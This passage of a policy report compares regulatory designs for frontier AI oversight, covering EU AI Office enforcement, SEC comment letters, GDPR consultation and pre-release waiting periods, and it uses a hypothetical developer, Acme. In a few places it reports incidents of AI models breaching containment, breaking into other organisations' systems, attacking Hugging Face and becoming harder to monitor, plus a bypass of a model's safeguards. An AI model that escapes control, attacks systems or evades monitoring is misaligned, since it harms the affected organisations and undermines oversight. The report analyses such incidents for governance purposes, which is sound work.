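| 91 | Demand documents and other information | The information must be necessary for assessing compliance, and the request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
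| 92 | Evaluate a model, and demand access to it | The documents are insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require compliance or mitigation measures, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer has broken the Act, failed to answer or give access, or failed to carry out a required measure |

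For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, a 3% fine would be €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that giving an inaccurate answer to a request or refusing access to a model can also lead to a fine. The Commission would not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

All of these powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In June 2026 the Commission was still consulting on draft rules for selecting independent experts for evaluations and for handling fines, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

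The Commission's power to require measures is limited. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is in Article 55. The Commission can require a developer to mitigate systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It could still fine the developer for breaking Article 55. The clause on restricting or recalling a model does not mention a prior evaluation, but withdrawing a model would be a drastic way to correct a badly written threshold.

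The Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission requires any measure. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter under Article 93(3) of the AI Act.

### Technical compliance dialogues

The Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which an official European Commission FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls "a first tool of choice". In these dialogues, officials assess how a developer is complying, ask questions and try to improve its practices. The Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

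The dialogues began well before August 2026. For a year the Office could read and criticise what developers sent, but it could not fine them or order them to do anything. This was an almost pure case of comment without a veto, since developers could ignore the criticism and release their models. It is hard to tell how often they did, because there appears to be no public account of what any dialogue changed.

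Since August these conversations have probably carried more weight, because the same officials can follow a question with a formal demand for information. Talking to the Office may also spare a cooperative developer such a demand. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some providers did not receive the first information requests because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them. This rewards developers for talking to the Office early, although outsiders cannot see whether they gave good answers.

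### The record since August 2026

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office made its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

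The Commission sent providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. According to Euractiv, it asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A developer that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then possibly a fine.

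The next requests concerned two incidents that summer, the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which one of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three other organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic had each volunteered some documents, but the Office found them inadequate and followed up with formal requests, according to a Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), relayed in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

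In November, the European Commission confirmed in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts appointed in June, contributed questions. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

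In September a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). But by early December the Commission appeared to have announced no model evaluation under Article 92, no required measure and no fine.

The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may also test the Act's scope. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the summer's incidents because they happened during testing. Signatories to the Code accept that they should manage risks during development too, and the Code cites two of the Act's recitals in support. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers. Virkkunen considers the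 existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

If the lawyers are right, the Office could still examine the security and monitoring of models already on sale, but it would have much less power over an unreleased model that escapes during a test.

### Do the powers give the reports force?

A model report is more useful to a regulator with enforcement powers than to one that can only comment. The developer has to write down, before or soon after release, why it thinks the model is safe and what would change that judgment. If one of those conditions later occurs and the developer does nothing, the Office can start from the developer's own statements, without first having to win a general scientific argument about acceptable risk.

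The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic provide some early support for this view. The companies had chosen which documents to hand over, and the Office could then demand more.

The Office probably cannot go much further. In July 2025 the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter praised its staff but warned that there were too few of them, that urgent deadlines took up their time, and that following developments at the frontier was therefore "nobody's job". *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported continued complaints about the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October 2026. The workload could also grow, since the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models might cross the 10^25 threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

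An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises in the November newsletter, points out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

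Even a well-staffed office can act too slowly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the Commission was still gathering information about it in late November. At that pace, a model could easily be out of use before the case about it ends. A recall also cannot retrieve model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

So far, the powers have improved the Office's access to information. It is less clear whether they can make a developer change its framework or hold back a model, because the Commission has not publicly tried. A few well-chosen cases might be enough to influence developers, since few companies build the most advanced models. But a developer that expects only more questions from the Office has little reason to give up a profitable release.

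### Acme and Heron

Acme would send the Office its biological-weapons threshold, which cannot be reached, by 22 February. An official who understood the wording could raise the problem in a technical compliance dialogue before release. Acme might reply that rival models already give novices the same help, and then release Heron on 1 June with an interim report.

The full report would arrive by 22 June. If Acme's tests showed that Heron gives novices real help with a known pathogen, Acme could not leave out the result just because Heron fell below its threshold. The Code requires every signatory to assess the risk of biological weapons, which it describes partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors. An official would see the result, the method and at least five samples, which is far more than Acme would have to tell California. But by then Heron could already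 have been on sale for three weeks.

The Commission could not order Acme to rewrite the threshold, because of the gap in Article 93. It could evaluate Heron and then require safeguards, or try to show that Acme had broken Article 55 and impose a fine. Acme might prefer to offer better safeguards during a structured dialogue, and the Commission could make that offer binding. Until one of these things happened, Acme could keep selling Heron and use the same threshold for its next model.

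## Regulator comment without a veto

Until August 2026, the AI Office could comment on what developers sent it but could not veto it, and its comments stayed private. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees what companies tell investors, has reviewed annual reports in roughly this way for decades, but it publishes its letters and the companies' replies, which has let researchers study the effects.

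### How the SEC reviews an annual report

A company with publicly traded shares files an annual report on its business, finances and risks. It does not need the SEC's permission to publish, and the review comes afterwards. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes the main steps of the review.

1. **Selection.** Section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to review every reporting company at least once every three years. Staff review some companies more often, for example because they are very large, have volatile share prices or have corrected their past accounts. The SEC keeps its other selection criteria secret.
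2. **Reading.** Staff in one of nine industry offices read the whole report, the financial statements and related discussion, or the passages on a single issue.
3. **Comment letter.** Staff may ask the company to explain something, amend the report or change what it discloses in future. Many reviews end without a letter, although Ryans (2021), in *Textual classification of SEC comment letters*, found that more than half produced one in most years.
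4. **Reply.** The company usually answers each comment in writing, and a good explanation is often enough. It can also ask more senior officials to reconsider a comment.
5. **Further rounds.** Staff may send more comments on the reply. Once the company has resolved them all, staff confirm in writing that the review is complete.
6. **Publication.** The SEC puts the letters and replies online no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. When it began doing this in May 2005, it waited at least 45 days, according to an announcement by the SEC (2011).

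A company can refuse to act on a staff comment, but a larger company may have to disclose the comment in its annual report. It must do so if it received the comment at least 180 days before the end of its financial year, the comment is still unresolved, and the company itself believes the comment is material.

SEC staff do not assess whether a company is well run or a good investment. If a company plans something reckless but describes the plan fully and clearly, the reviewers have little to object to. The SEC's enforcement division can sue a company for misleading investors, though, so companies have some reason to take even a polite question from the reviewers seriously.

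Just under 300 employees, mostly accountants and lawyers, do this work, covering more than 7,400 companies. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Improved Documentation and Guidance Can Help Strengthen Corporation Finance's Disclosure Review Program* (2025), they completed 6,695 reviews of annual reports and 3,352 reviews of filings about share offerings, mergers and shareholder votes in the two financial years to September 2024. That is about 17 reviews a year for each employee, though few of the reviews of annual reports covered the whole report.

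The inspector general found that the staff had met the three-year requirement. But only one of the nine offices consistently recorded why it had chosen companies for extra reviews. The internal guidance on choosing them had been a draft since 2017 and covered only one of the six factors in the statute. The programme was also shrinking. Since February 2025, 27 of its 299 employees had left or agreed to leave.

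### Share offerings and the 2025 shutdown

Comments have more force when a company wants to sell shares to the public. The company must first file a registration statement, which describes the business and the offering. As Davis Polk (2025) explains, the statement takes effect automatically after 20 days unless the SEC issues a stop order. But companies customarily put a "delaying amendment" on the cover, which postpones the effective date until the SEC declares the statement effective. Staff normally declare it effective only after the company has resolved their comments. They can also put off reviewing a seriously deficient statement until the company fixes it, according to the SEC's *Division to Release through EDGAR Serious Deficiencies Letters* (2018).

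| | Annual report | Registration statement |
|---|---|---|
| When staff comment | After publication | Before the company can sell the shares |
| What the company wants from staff | The end of the review | A declaration that lets the sale go ahead |
| If staff do nothing | The report stands | The sale waits, unless the company drops the delaying amendment |

Companies give up their right to go ahead after 20 days partly because they would otherwise have to set the share price weeks in advance and risk the market moving before the sale. Rule 430A lets a company leave the price out of its registration statement and set it just before the sale, but typically not if it relies on the 20-day route.

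The federal government shutdown of 1 October to 12 November 2025 tested how much companies would give up to get a review. The SEC's skeleton crew was not reviewing registration statements or declaring them effective, according to Olshan's *SEC Updates Guidance for Issuers to Launch their IPOs*. Companies could wait, or they could remove the delaying amendment and proceed after 20 days without a review. On 9 October the SEC made the second option much more attractive. It announced that it would not recommend enforcement action against companies that took this route and left out the price, according to Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025).

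Going ahead still carried a legal risk because the laws against securities fraud applied with or without a review, so Ropes & Gray (2025) advised companies to consider how they would deal with unresolved comments. *Corp Fin Issues Timely Post-Shutdown Guidance* (2025) reports that when the staff returned, they essentially promised not to obstruct these offerings. Companies did not have to restore the delaying amendment, according to Winston & Strawn's *Back in Business*. After the 2018–2019 shutdown, by contrast, many of the companies that had removed it put it back once the SEC reopened, according to *Government Shutdown Blues* (2025).

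Companies evidently heed these comments in large part because they need a declaration that only the staff can give. When the SEC relaxed the pricing rule during the shutdown, companies could proceed without that declaration, and liability for misleading investors was the main remaining check on them. The shutdown is a limited test, since some of these companies had probably answered most of the staff's comments before it began.

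If a regulator could only comment, an AI developer would need nothing comparable from it and could adopt a new safety framework or release a model at any time. The annual report is therefore the better comparison for AI, unless a law also imposes a waiting period before release.

### What the letters change

Cassell, Dreher and Myers (2013), in *Reviewing the SEC's Review Process*, studied comment letters on annual reports. Apart from the factors in section 408, companies were more likely to receive a letter if they had low profits, complex businesses, small audit firms or weak governance. They also found that a letter was more likely to lead to a restatement, a formal correction of published accounts, at smaller companies and those with small audit firms. Comments on accounting cost more to resolve than others, largely because questions about how to classify an item or value an asset took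 longer to settle.

In *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* (2017), Johnston and Petacchi found that more than 17% of the cases they examined led the company to amend its filing immediately, often changing the financial statements or the notes to them. Investors seem to have benefited. After companies resolved the comments, share prices responded more strongly to their earnings announcements, and traders' fear of dealing with someone better informed added less to the gap between buying and selling prices. Companies did not start to volunteer more information, so that did not cause the improvement. Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson, in *SEC comment letters and firm disclosure* (2017), also found that comment letters were associated with better information for investors.

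A letter can also influence companies that never receive one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied the section of the annual report where companies describe their risks. Companies without a letter changed this section more in the following year if the SEC had commented on the risk section of the industry leader, a close rival or many competitors. After a comment on the leader, they also wrote more about their own risks and used less boilerplate. This made them less likely to receive a comment on their next report.

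The study by Brown and colleagues is probably the most relevant to AI, because a risk section, like a safety framework, is mostly prose about what might go wrong. But in all of this research, the SEC did not choose at random which companies received letters, so some of the improvement might have happened without them.

All of these findings concern the clarity and accuracy of what companies disclose. A restatement corrects the accounts but doesn't change how the company does business. There is less evidence about conduct, and it is mixed. Li's research review, *Determinants and Consequences of SEC Comment Letters*, cites two relevant studies. Kubick and colleagues (2016) found that companies paid higher effective tax rates after the SEC asked them about tax, which suggests that they had become less aggressive in avoiding it. Cunningham and colleagues (2020) found that after a letter, companies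 did less to manage their earnings through accounting estimates but more through real business decisions, such as cutting spending to meet a profit target, which are harder for readers of the accounts to detect.

Li also reports higher audit fees and more insider trading as unintended consequences. Executives know about a letter weeks or months before the public does, and some apparently use that time to sell shares.

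### Written advice from data-protection authorities

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies a version of this design directly to conduct. Under Article 36, an organisation must consult its national data-protection authority before processing personal data if its own assessment finds a high risk to people that it cannot sufficiently reduce. The organisation sends the authority its assessment, the purposes of the processing and its planned safeguards. A city might have to do this before installing facial recognition cameras.

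If the authority thinks the plan would break the GDPR, perhaps because the organisation has not done enough to identify or reduce the risk, it must give written advice within eight weeks. It can take six more weeks for a complex case, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information. The advice is not binding, but the same authority can ban the processing under Article 58, so ignoring the advice is much riskier than disputing an SEC comment about a footnote.

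For a dangerous technology, this procedure has two advantages over the SEC's: the advice comes before the activity starts, and it covers the safeguards themselves as well as their description. However, Article 36 does not require anyone to publish the advice, so other organisations may learn nothing from it. The organisation also decides whether the remaining risk is high, so if it underestimates that risk, by mistake or deliberately, it never has to consult the regulator.

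### Proposals for AI

No American frontier AI law requires an official to comment on developers' frameworks. The FRONTIER Act would not either, judging by the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the many other duties the Under Secretary's office would have: receiving frameworks, audit reports and verifiers' assessments, reviewing reports of catastrophic risk, and licensing the verifiers. It criticises the bill for doing little to set up that office.

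The closest proposal is OpenAI's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that CAISI, once it has the staff and expertise, evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI would test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and could recommend improvements, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

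This plan goes further than SEC review, because the evaluators would test the product instead of only reading about it. But it has no equivalent process for the framework. CAISI might report that a model gives novices real help with a pathogen without asking why the developer's threshold had not caught it. The developer would also publish the findings, and could present them flatteringly unless CAISI released its own text.

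*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a provision-by-provision critique from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the evaluation would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows. The shutdown supports this concern, since the SEC's right to comment had little effect while nobody was there to use it. Khan contrasts the plan with one that Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests.

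Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry-funded body of technical experts modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's authority. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in July it was still unclear what assessments the Trump administration's own proposal would require or what role the SEC would have. FINRA can discipline its members, so a body that closely copied it would have more power than a regulator that can only comment.

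Outside researchers already write something like comment letters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses published frameworks item by item. It gave Google DeepMind 10% on consulting the public or regulators about how much risk is acceptable, because it found no evidence that the company had asked either. Google DeepMind does not have to reply, but an official process would require it to.

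An official would also have to decide what to comment on. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) separates reviews of whether a company follows its framework from reviews of whether the framework is adequate. Illinois's auditors will review whether companies follow their frameworks, so an official's comments would add more if they dealt with adequacy.

### What comments on frameworks would need

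A law could require a regulator to send written comments on every new or materially changed framework, and require the developer to answer. The regulator would publish the exchange, and the developer would list any unresolved comments in its next framework. This would follow the SEC's procedure for annual reports fairly closely. Whether it would produce similar results depends on the regulator's staff, publication, the law about misleading statements, and who reads the letters.

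**Staff.** The regulator would need few reviewers, but their work would be harder than that of their SEC counterparts. If twelve developers each revised their framework five times a year, fewer than four people could read the resulting 60 documents at the SEC's pace. But an SEC accountant can compare a report with detailed accounting standards, whereas a reviewer of a biological-weapons threshold has no agreed standard and needs to know some biology. Managers also know far more about their companies than SEC reviewers do. *The SEC's Use of Voluntary Disclosure for the Oversight of Mandatory Disclosure* (Li, Rogo and colleagues, 2023) examines this gap, which would surely be wider for an unreleased model. In a small office, much would also depend on who was hired. *Styles of regulators* (Do and Zhang, 2017) found that even at the SEC, individual reviewers' habits had "surprisingly large" effects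 on the letters, the cost of answering them and the quality of companies' reporting.

Other developers could learn from a regulator's letter only if it were published. Publication may also make the recipient more careful. According to Audit Analytics' *Literature Review*, Duro, Heese and Ormazabal found that the quality of companies' financial reporting improved after the SEC began releasing its letters, and that investors responded more strongly to the earnings of companies under review.

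An AI regulator would have to redact some details, and it should probably also publish the letters sooner than the SEC does. The SEC publishes nothing until a review is over, so a company can delay embarrassment by dragging out the exchange. An AI developer could release a model and replace it before the letters became public. Publishing the first letter and reply on a fixed date would prevent such delays.

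A company that answers the SEC falsely risks a fraud case. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could create a similar risk for AI developers in California. The law's good-faith defence would be harder to argue after an official had explained in writing why a statement was misleading. But the ban would not cover a developer that accurately described a weak safeguard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Without such a duty, a regulator that shows a safeguard is inadequate may have no way to make the developer improve it.

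Ryans found that share prices did not respond, on average, when the SEC published a comment letter. Professionals with something to lose seem to react more dependably. Auditors, for instance, raise their fees for companies that receive letters because they reassess the risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputation, according to Bocconi University's *When the SEC Sends Comment Letters, Auditing Services Get More Pricey*.

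SEC staff already review some AI companies' filings in this way. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that an investor group said it was waiting for the SEC's comments to see whether staff had questioned the company's accounting. The SEC has since released the letters, according to Usvyatsky and McKenna's *Post Mortem*. Anthropic's registration statement has 90 pages on risk and warns that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). But SEC staff read such passages on behalf of investors, so they might ask whether Anthropic has explained what a disaster would cost its shareholders, and would have no particular reason to ask whether its biology tests are any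 good.

A regulator's comments on safety frameworks would need readers who care about the public and have some power over the developer. The EU's AI Office is a good candidate because it could formally demand the evidence if a developer gave an American regulator an evasive reply. A state attorney general could use the regulator's comments and the developer's replies in a lawsuit. Government buyers could refuse to use a model while serious comments remained unresolved, much as OpenAI proposes to keep unevaluated models off federal systems.

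### Acme receives a letter

A reviewer who knew some biology would probably find the flaw in Acme's framework on a first reading, and might write: "Please describe a model that Acme could plausibly build that would reach this threshold. Please also explain why you disregard help that other AI models could give."

The first question is hard for Acme to answer safely. If it admits that it cannot describe such a model, it tells customers, journalists and regulators that its threshold will never trigger any safeguards. If it claims that such a model is likely, it may be making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A vague answer would invite a second letter. Acme might well decide that rewriting the threshold is easier, and a rival with similar wording might quietly change its own framework after reading the exchange.

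But Acme could also answer honestly that it considers only the danger its own models add, that it does not expect any of them to reach the threshold soon, and that it disagrees with the reviewer. It would then list the comment as unresolved and release Heron on 1 June as planned. The public would understand the defect much better than under SB 53, but Heron would still give novices the same help.

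Under the GDPR model, a regulator could give written advice on Heron's safeguards before the release, and one with the power to ban the release could insist on better safeguards. But Acme would have to consult the regulator only if it concluded that Heron posed a high risk, and it would conclude the opposite if it relied on its own threshold. A law modelled on Article 36 would therefore have to base the duty to consult on something Acme does not define, such as the computing power used in training.

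## Advance notice and waiting periods before release

If a regulator can only comment, its criticism may arrive after the model is on sale. A legislature can prevent this by requiring the developer to notify the regulator and then wait for a fixed period before release. If the regulator has not objected by the end of that period, the developer may go ahead.

Notice, waiting periods and approval differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Suppose a developer, Acme, wants to release a model called Heron on 1 June 2027, and the law requires a 30-day wait before release.

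| Rule | What Acme must do | What happens if the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | File by the day of release | Heron goes on sale on 1 June |
| Waiting period | File by 2 May, then wait | Heron goes on sale on 1 June |
| Approval | Apply, then wait for a decision | Heron stays off the market |

Officials need some power to object during a waiting period. Otherwise, the 30 days give them time to read but no way to act on what they find.

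### Mergers and drug trials

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires American companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. The companies must normally then wait 30 days before completing the deal, though officials can end the wait early. If officials are worried, they send a "second request", a demand for documents and data that can take the companies months to answer. The companies must then wait until 30 days after substantially complying. The agencies cannot block the merger themselves and have to persuade a court to do so.

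Companies reported 1,805 transactions in the financial year to September 2023, and 37 of them, about 2%, led to a second request, according to the two agencies' annual report. Officials see most large deals in advance but investigate very few in depth. Companies sometimes withdraw a filing and resubmit it, which gives officials another 30 days, in the hope of avoiding a second request. If the agencies let the waiting period run out, they have not approved the merger and can still sue over it later.

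Advance notice seems to affect what companies do. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) examines what happened after Congress sharply raised the size above which companies must report a planned merger. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and more of them were between competitors. Antitrust agencies could still challenge these mergers but rarely did so without being notified.

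Drug trials have a similar wait. A company that wants to test a new drug on people sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The company may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives these, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". The FDA can do this if the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has supplied too little information to judge the risk. The second ground prevents a company from submitting too little information and waiting out the 30 days. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) found that the FDA put about 9% of one year's applications on hold.

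The company will also need the FDA's approval to sell the drug, so it has a good reason to answer reviewers properly. The 30-day wait comes before the first volunteer takes the drug, often years before anyone can buy it.

A regulator of frontier AI would receive far fewer filings than the merger agencies, but it would probably want to look closely at nearly all of them. Most mergers are harmless, and officials can often see this from the companies' market shares. Nobody has an equally quick way to tell which new models are harmless.

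### How Congress changed the default for new chemicals

The 2016 change to American chemicals law is close to a test of the default rule, because Congress reversed the rule but kept the same regulator and 90-day period.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical. The EPA could extend the wait to 180 days. If the agency did nothing in that time, the company could start production.

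The EPA had to make findings about a chemical's risks before restricting it, but companies did not have to test a chemical before filing. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. By then the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed, or 11%. The 3,500 include chemicals whose makers withdrew their notices.

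Since June 2016 the EPA has had to decide whether each new chemical is likely to present an unreasonable risk, and a company may not start producing the chemical until the EPA has decided. If officials have too little information to decide, they must issue an order restricting the chemical. If they miss the 90-day deadline, the EPA has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

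**Delays and backlogs.** The new rule applied immediately to notices already under review, and the queue grew to more than 600 cases, about twice the usual number. The EPA announced in August 2017 that it had cleared the backlog. But the GAO found in 2023 that since 2017 the EPA had typically completed fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days, partly because of poor workforce planning.

The EPA rarely imposed conditions on new chemicals before the law changed in 2016. It did so much more often soon afterward, though how often depended on who ran the agency. Under the first Trump administration, officials began to clear some chemicals without an order, relying instead on separate rules about uses the company had not proposed. The Biden administration ended that practice in March 2021.

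The slow reviews also put pressure on the EPA's staff. Several scientists complained that managers had pushed them to play down the dangers of new chemicals, and in 2024 the EPA's inspector general found that the agency had retaliated against three of them.

Along with the default, Congress changed how the EPA judges a chemical's risk in 2016. It told the agency to ignore costs and to consider any reasonably foreseeable use, not just the uses a company planned. These changes would probably have led to more restrictions even if companies could still have sold a chemical when the EPA missed its deadline. The delays are easier to attribute to the new default, because an unfinished review used to end automatically at the deadline. But this also makes the old system look faster than it was, since some reviews ended on time only because the EPA didn't have to reach a conclusion.

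If an AI regulator missed its deadlines as often as the EPA, an approval rule would delay most new models, some of them perhaps until a rival had made them obsolete. With a waiting period, most would be released before the same regulator had finished reviewing them. The FDA's rule for drug trials is a sensible compromise for a small office. A trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't object during the waiting period, but officials can put it on hold for lack of evidence without having to prove that the drug is dangerous.

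### From a 90-day draft to voluntary access

No American law makes an AI developer wait before releasing a model, so the federal government has relied on requests. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after their release. CAISI's current agreements are also voluntary, so a developer can release a model before CAISI has finished testing it.

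The White House began to consider firmer oversight after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its model Mythos had formidable hacking abilities. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing models as the FDA licenses medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected. A draft executive order then proposed that developers voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 90 days before release.

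President Trump signed the final order on 2 June, with the 90 days cut to 30. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, describe how it is meant to work:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model".
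3. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
4. The developer then releases it to "trusted partners", which it selects in collaboration with the government, before any broad public release.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers have no duty to wait and officials have no power to object, so the order creates neither an approval requirement nor a true waiting period. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute.

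Some observers thought the order might still lead to licensing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government test for dangerous abilities is the groundwork a mandatory system would need. Kristian Stout's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (ICLE, 2026) welcomes the voluntary approach but warns that it could become a "de facto gatekeeping regime" that favours established companies.

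Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

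The two sides disagree about why this happened. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

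The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and arranged to discuss it with industry the next day. A White House official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details of the contents. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, lists some of what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

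On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry on "super intelligence". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six companies signed the accord, which is also voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These subjects concern how a company governs itself more than when it may release a model.

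### Could a developer refuse?

Conner's Lawfare article calls this a "de facto AI model licensing system", an argument Conner had already made at length for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. On this view, no single step creates a licensing regime, but together the steps amount to one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when the public can have it, and the export order shows other companies what may happen if they resist.

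Whether that is right depends on the consequences of refusing. Developers have the most to fear from the export power because it works so quickly. The Commerce Department most likely relied on its power to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to Rozenshtein it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

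The legal basis for doing so is open to challenge. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on American servers, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to them. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, neither export law nor sanctions law squarely supports the order. A developer might therefore win in court, but while it fought the case it would have to keep its newest model off the market or risk penalties for breaking export law. Anthropic complied with the order within hours.

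A developer that declines to take part also risks milder consequences. Levi and colleagues think it could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming a trusted partner for other companies' models. In a separate dispute, the Defense Department has tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

Conner's description seems fair in the case of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch but waited until the government agreed, as it would have under an approval system. OpenAI gave up a freedom it formally had, much as companies selling shares give up their right to proceed after 20 days because they want the SEC's declaration. Those companies at least know what they will get in return and roughly what the SEC's staff will ask.

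It is less clear that a general system exists. The government acted against Anthropic over a flaw in a model that was already on sale, which does not show that the government would punish a company merely for refusing early access. OpenAI's 12-day wait was also well within the 30 days in the June order. A developer that declined to share a model and released it anyway would be a stronger test, but no such case seems to have become public.

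If this is licensing, it lacks most of the safeguards that make a licensing law tolerable, such as a published standard, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. Conner worries that a president could favour companies in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a powerful model. The arrangement is also a poor guarantee of safety, because it depends on officials caring about a particular danger, and the June order's test covers only cyberattacks. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

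### Is release the right moment?

Every American arrangement described so far centers on release to customers or partners. But developers usually use a new model internally before releasing it, and a thief or an employee could misuse it during that time. OpenAI had not released the experimental models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

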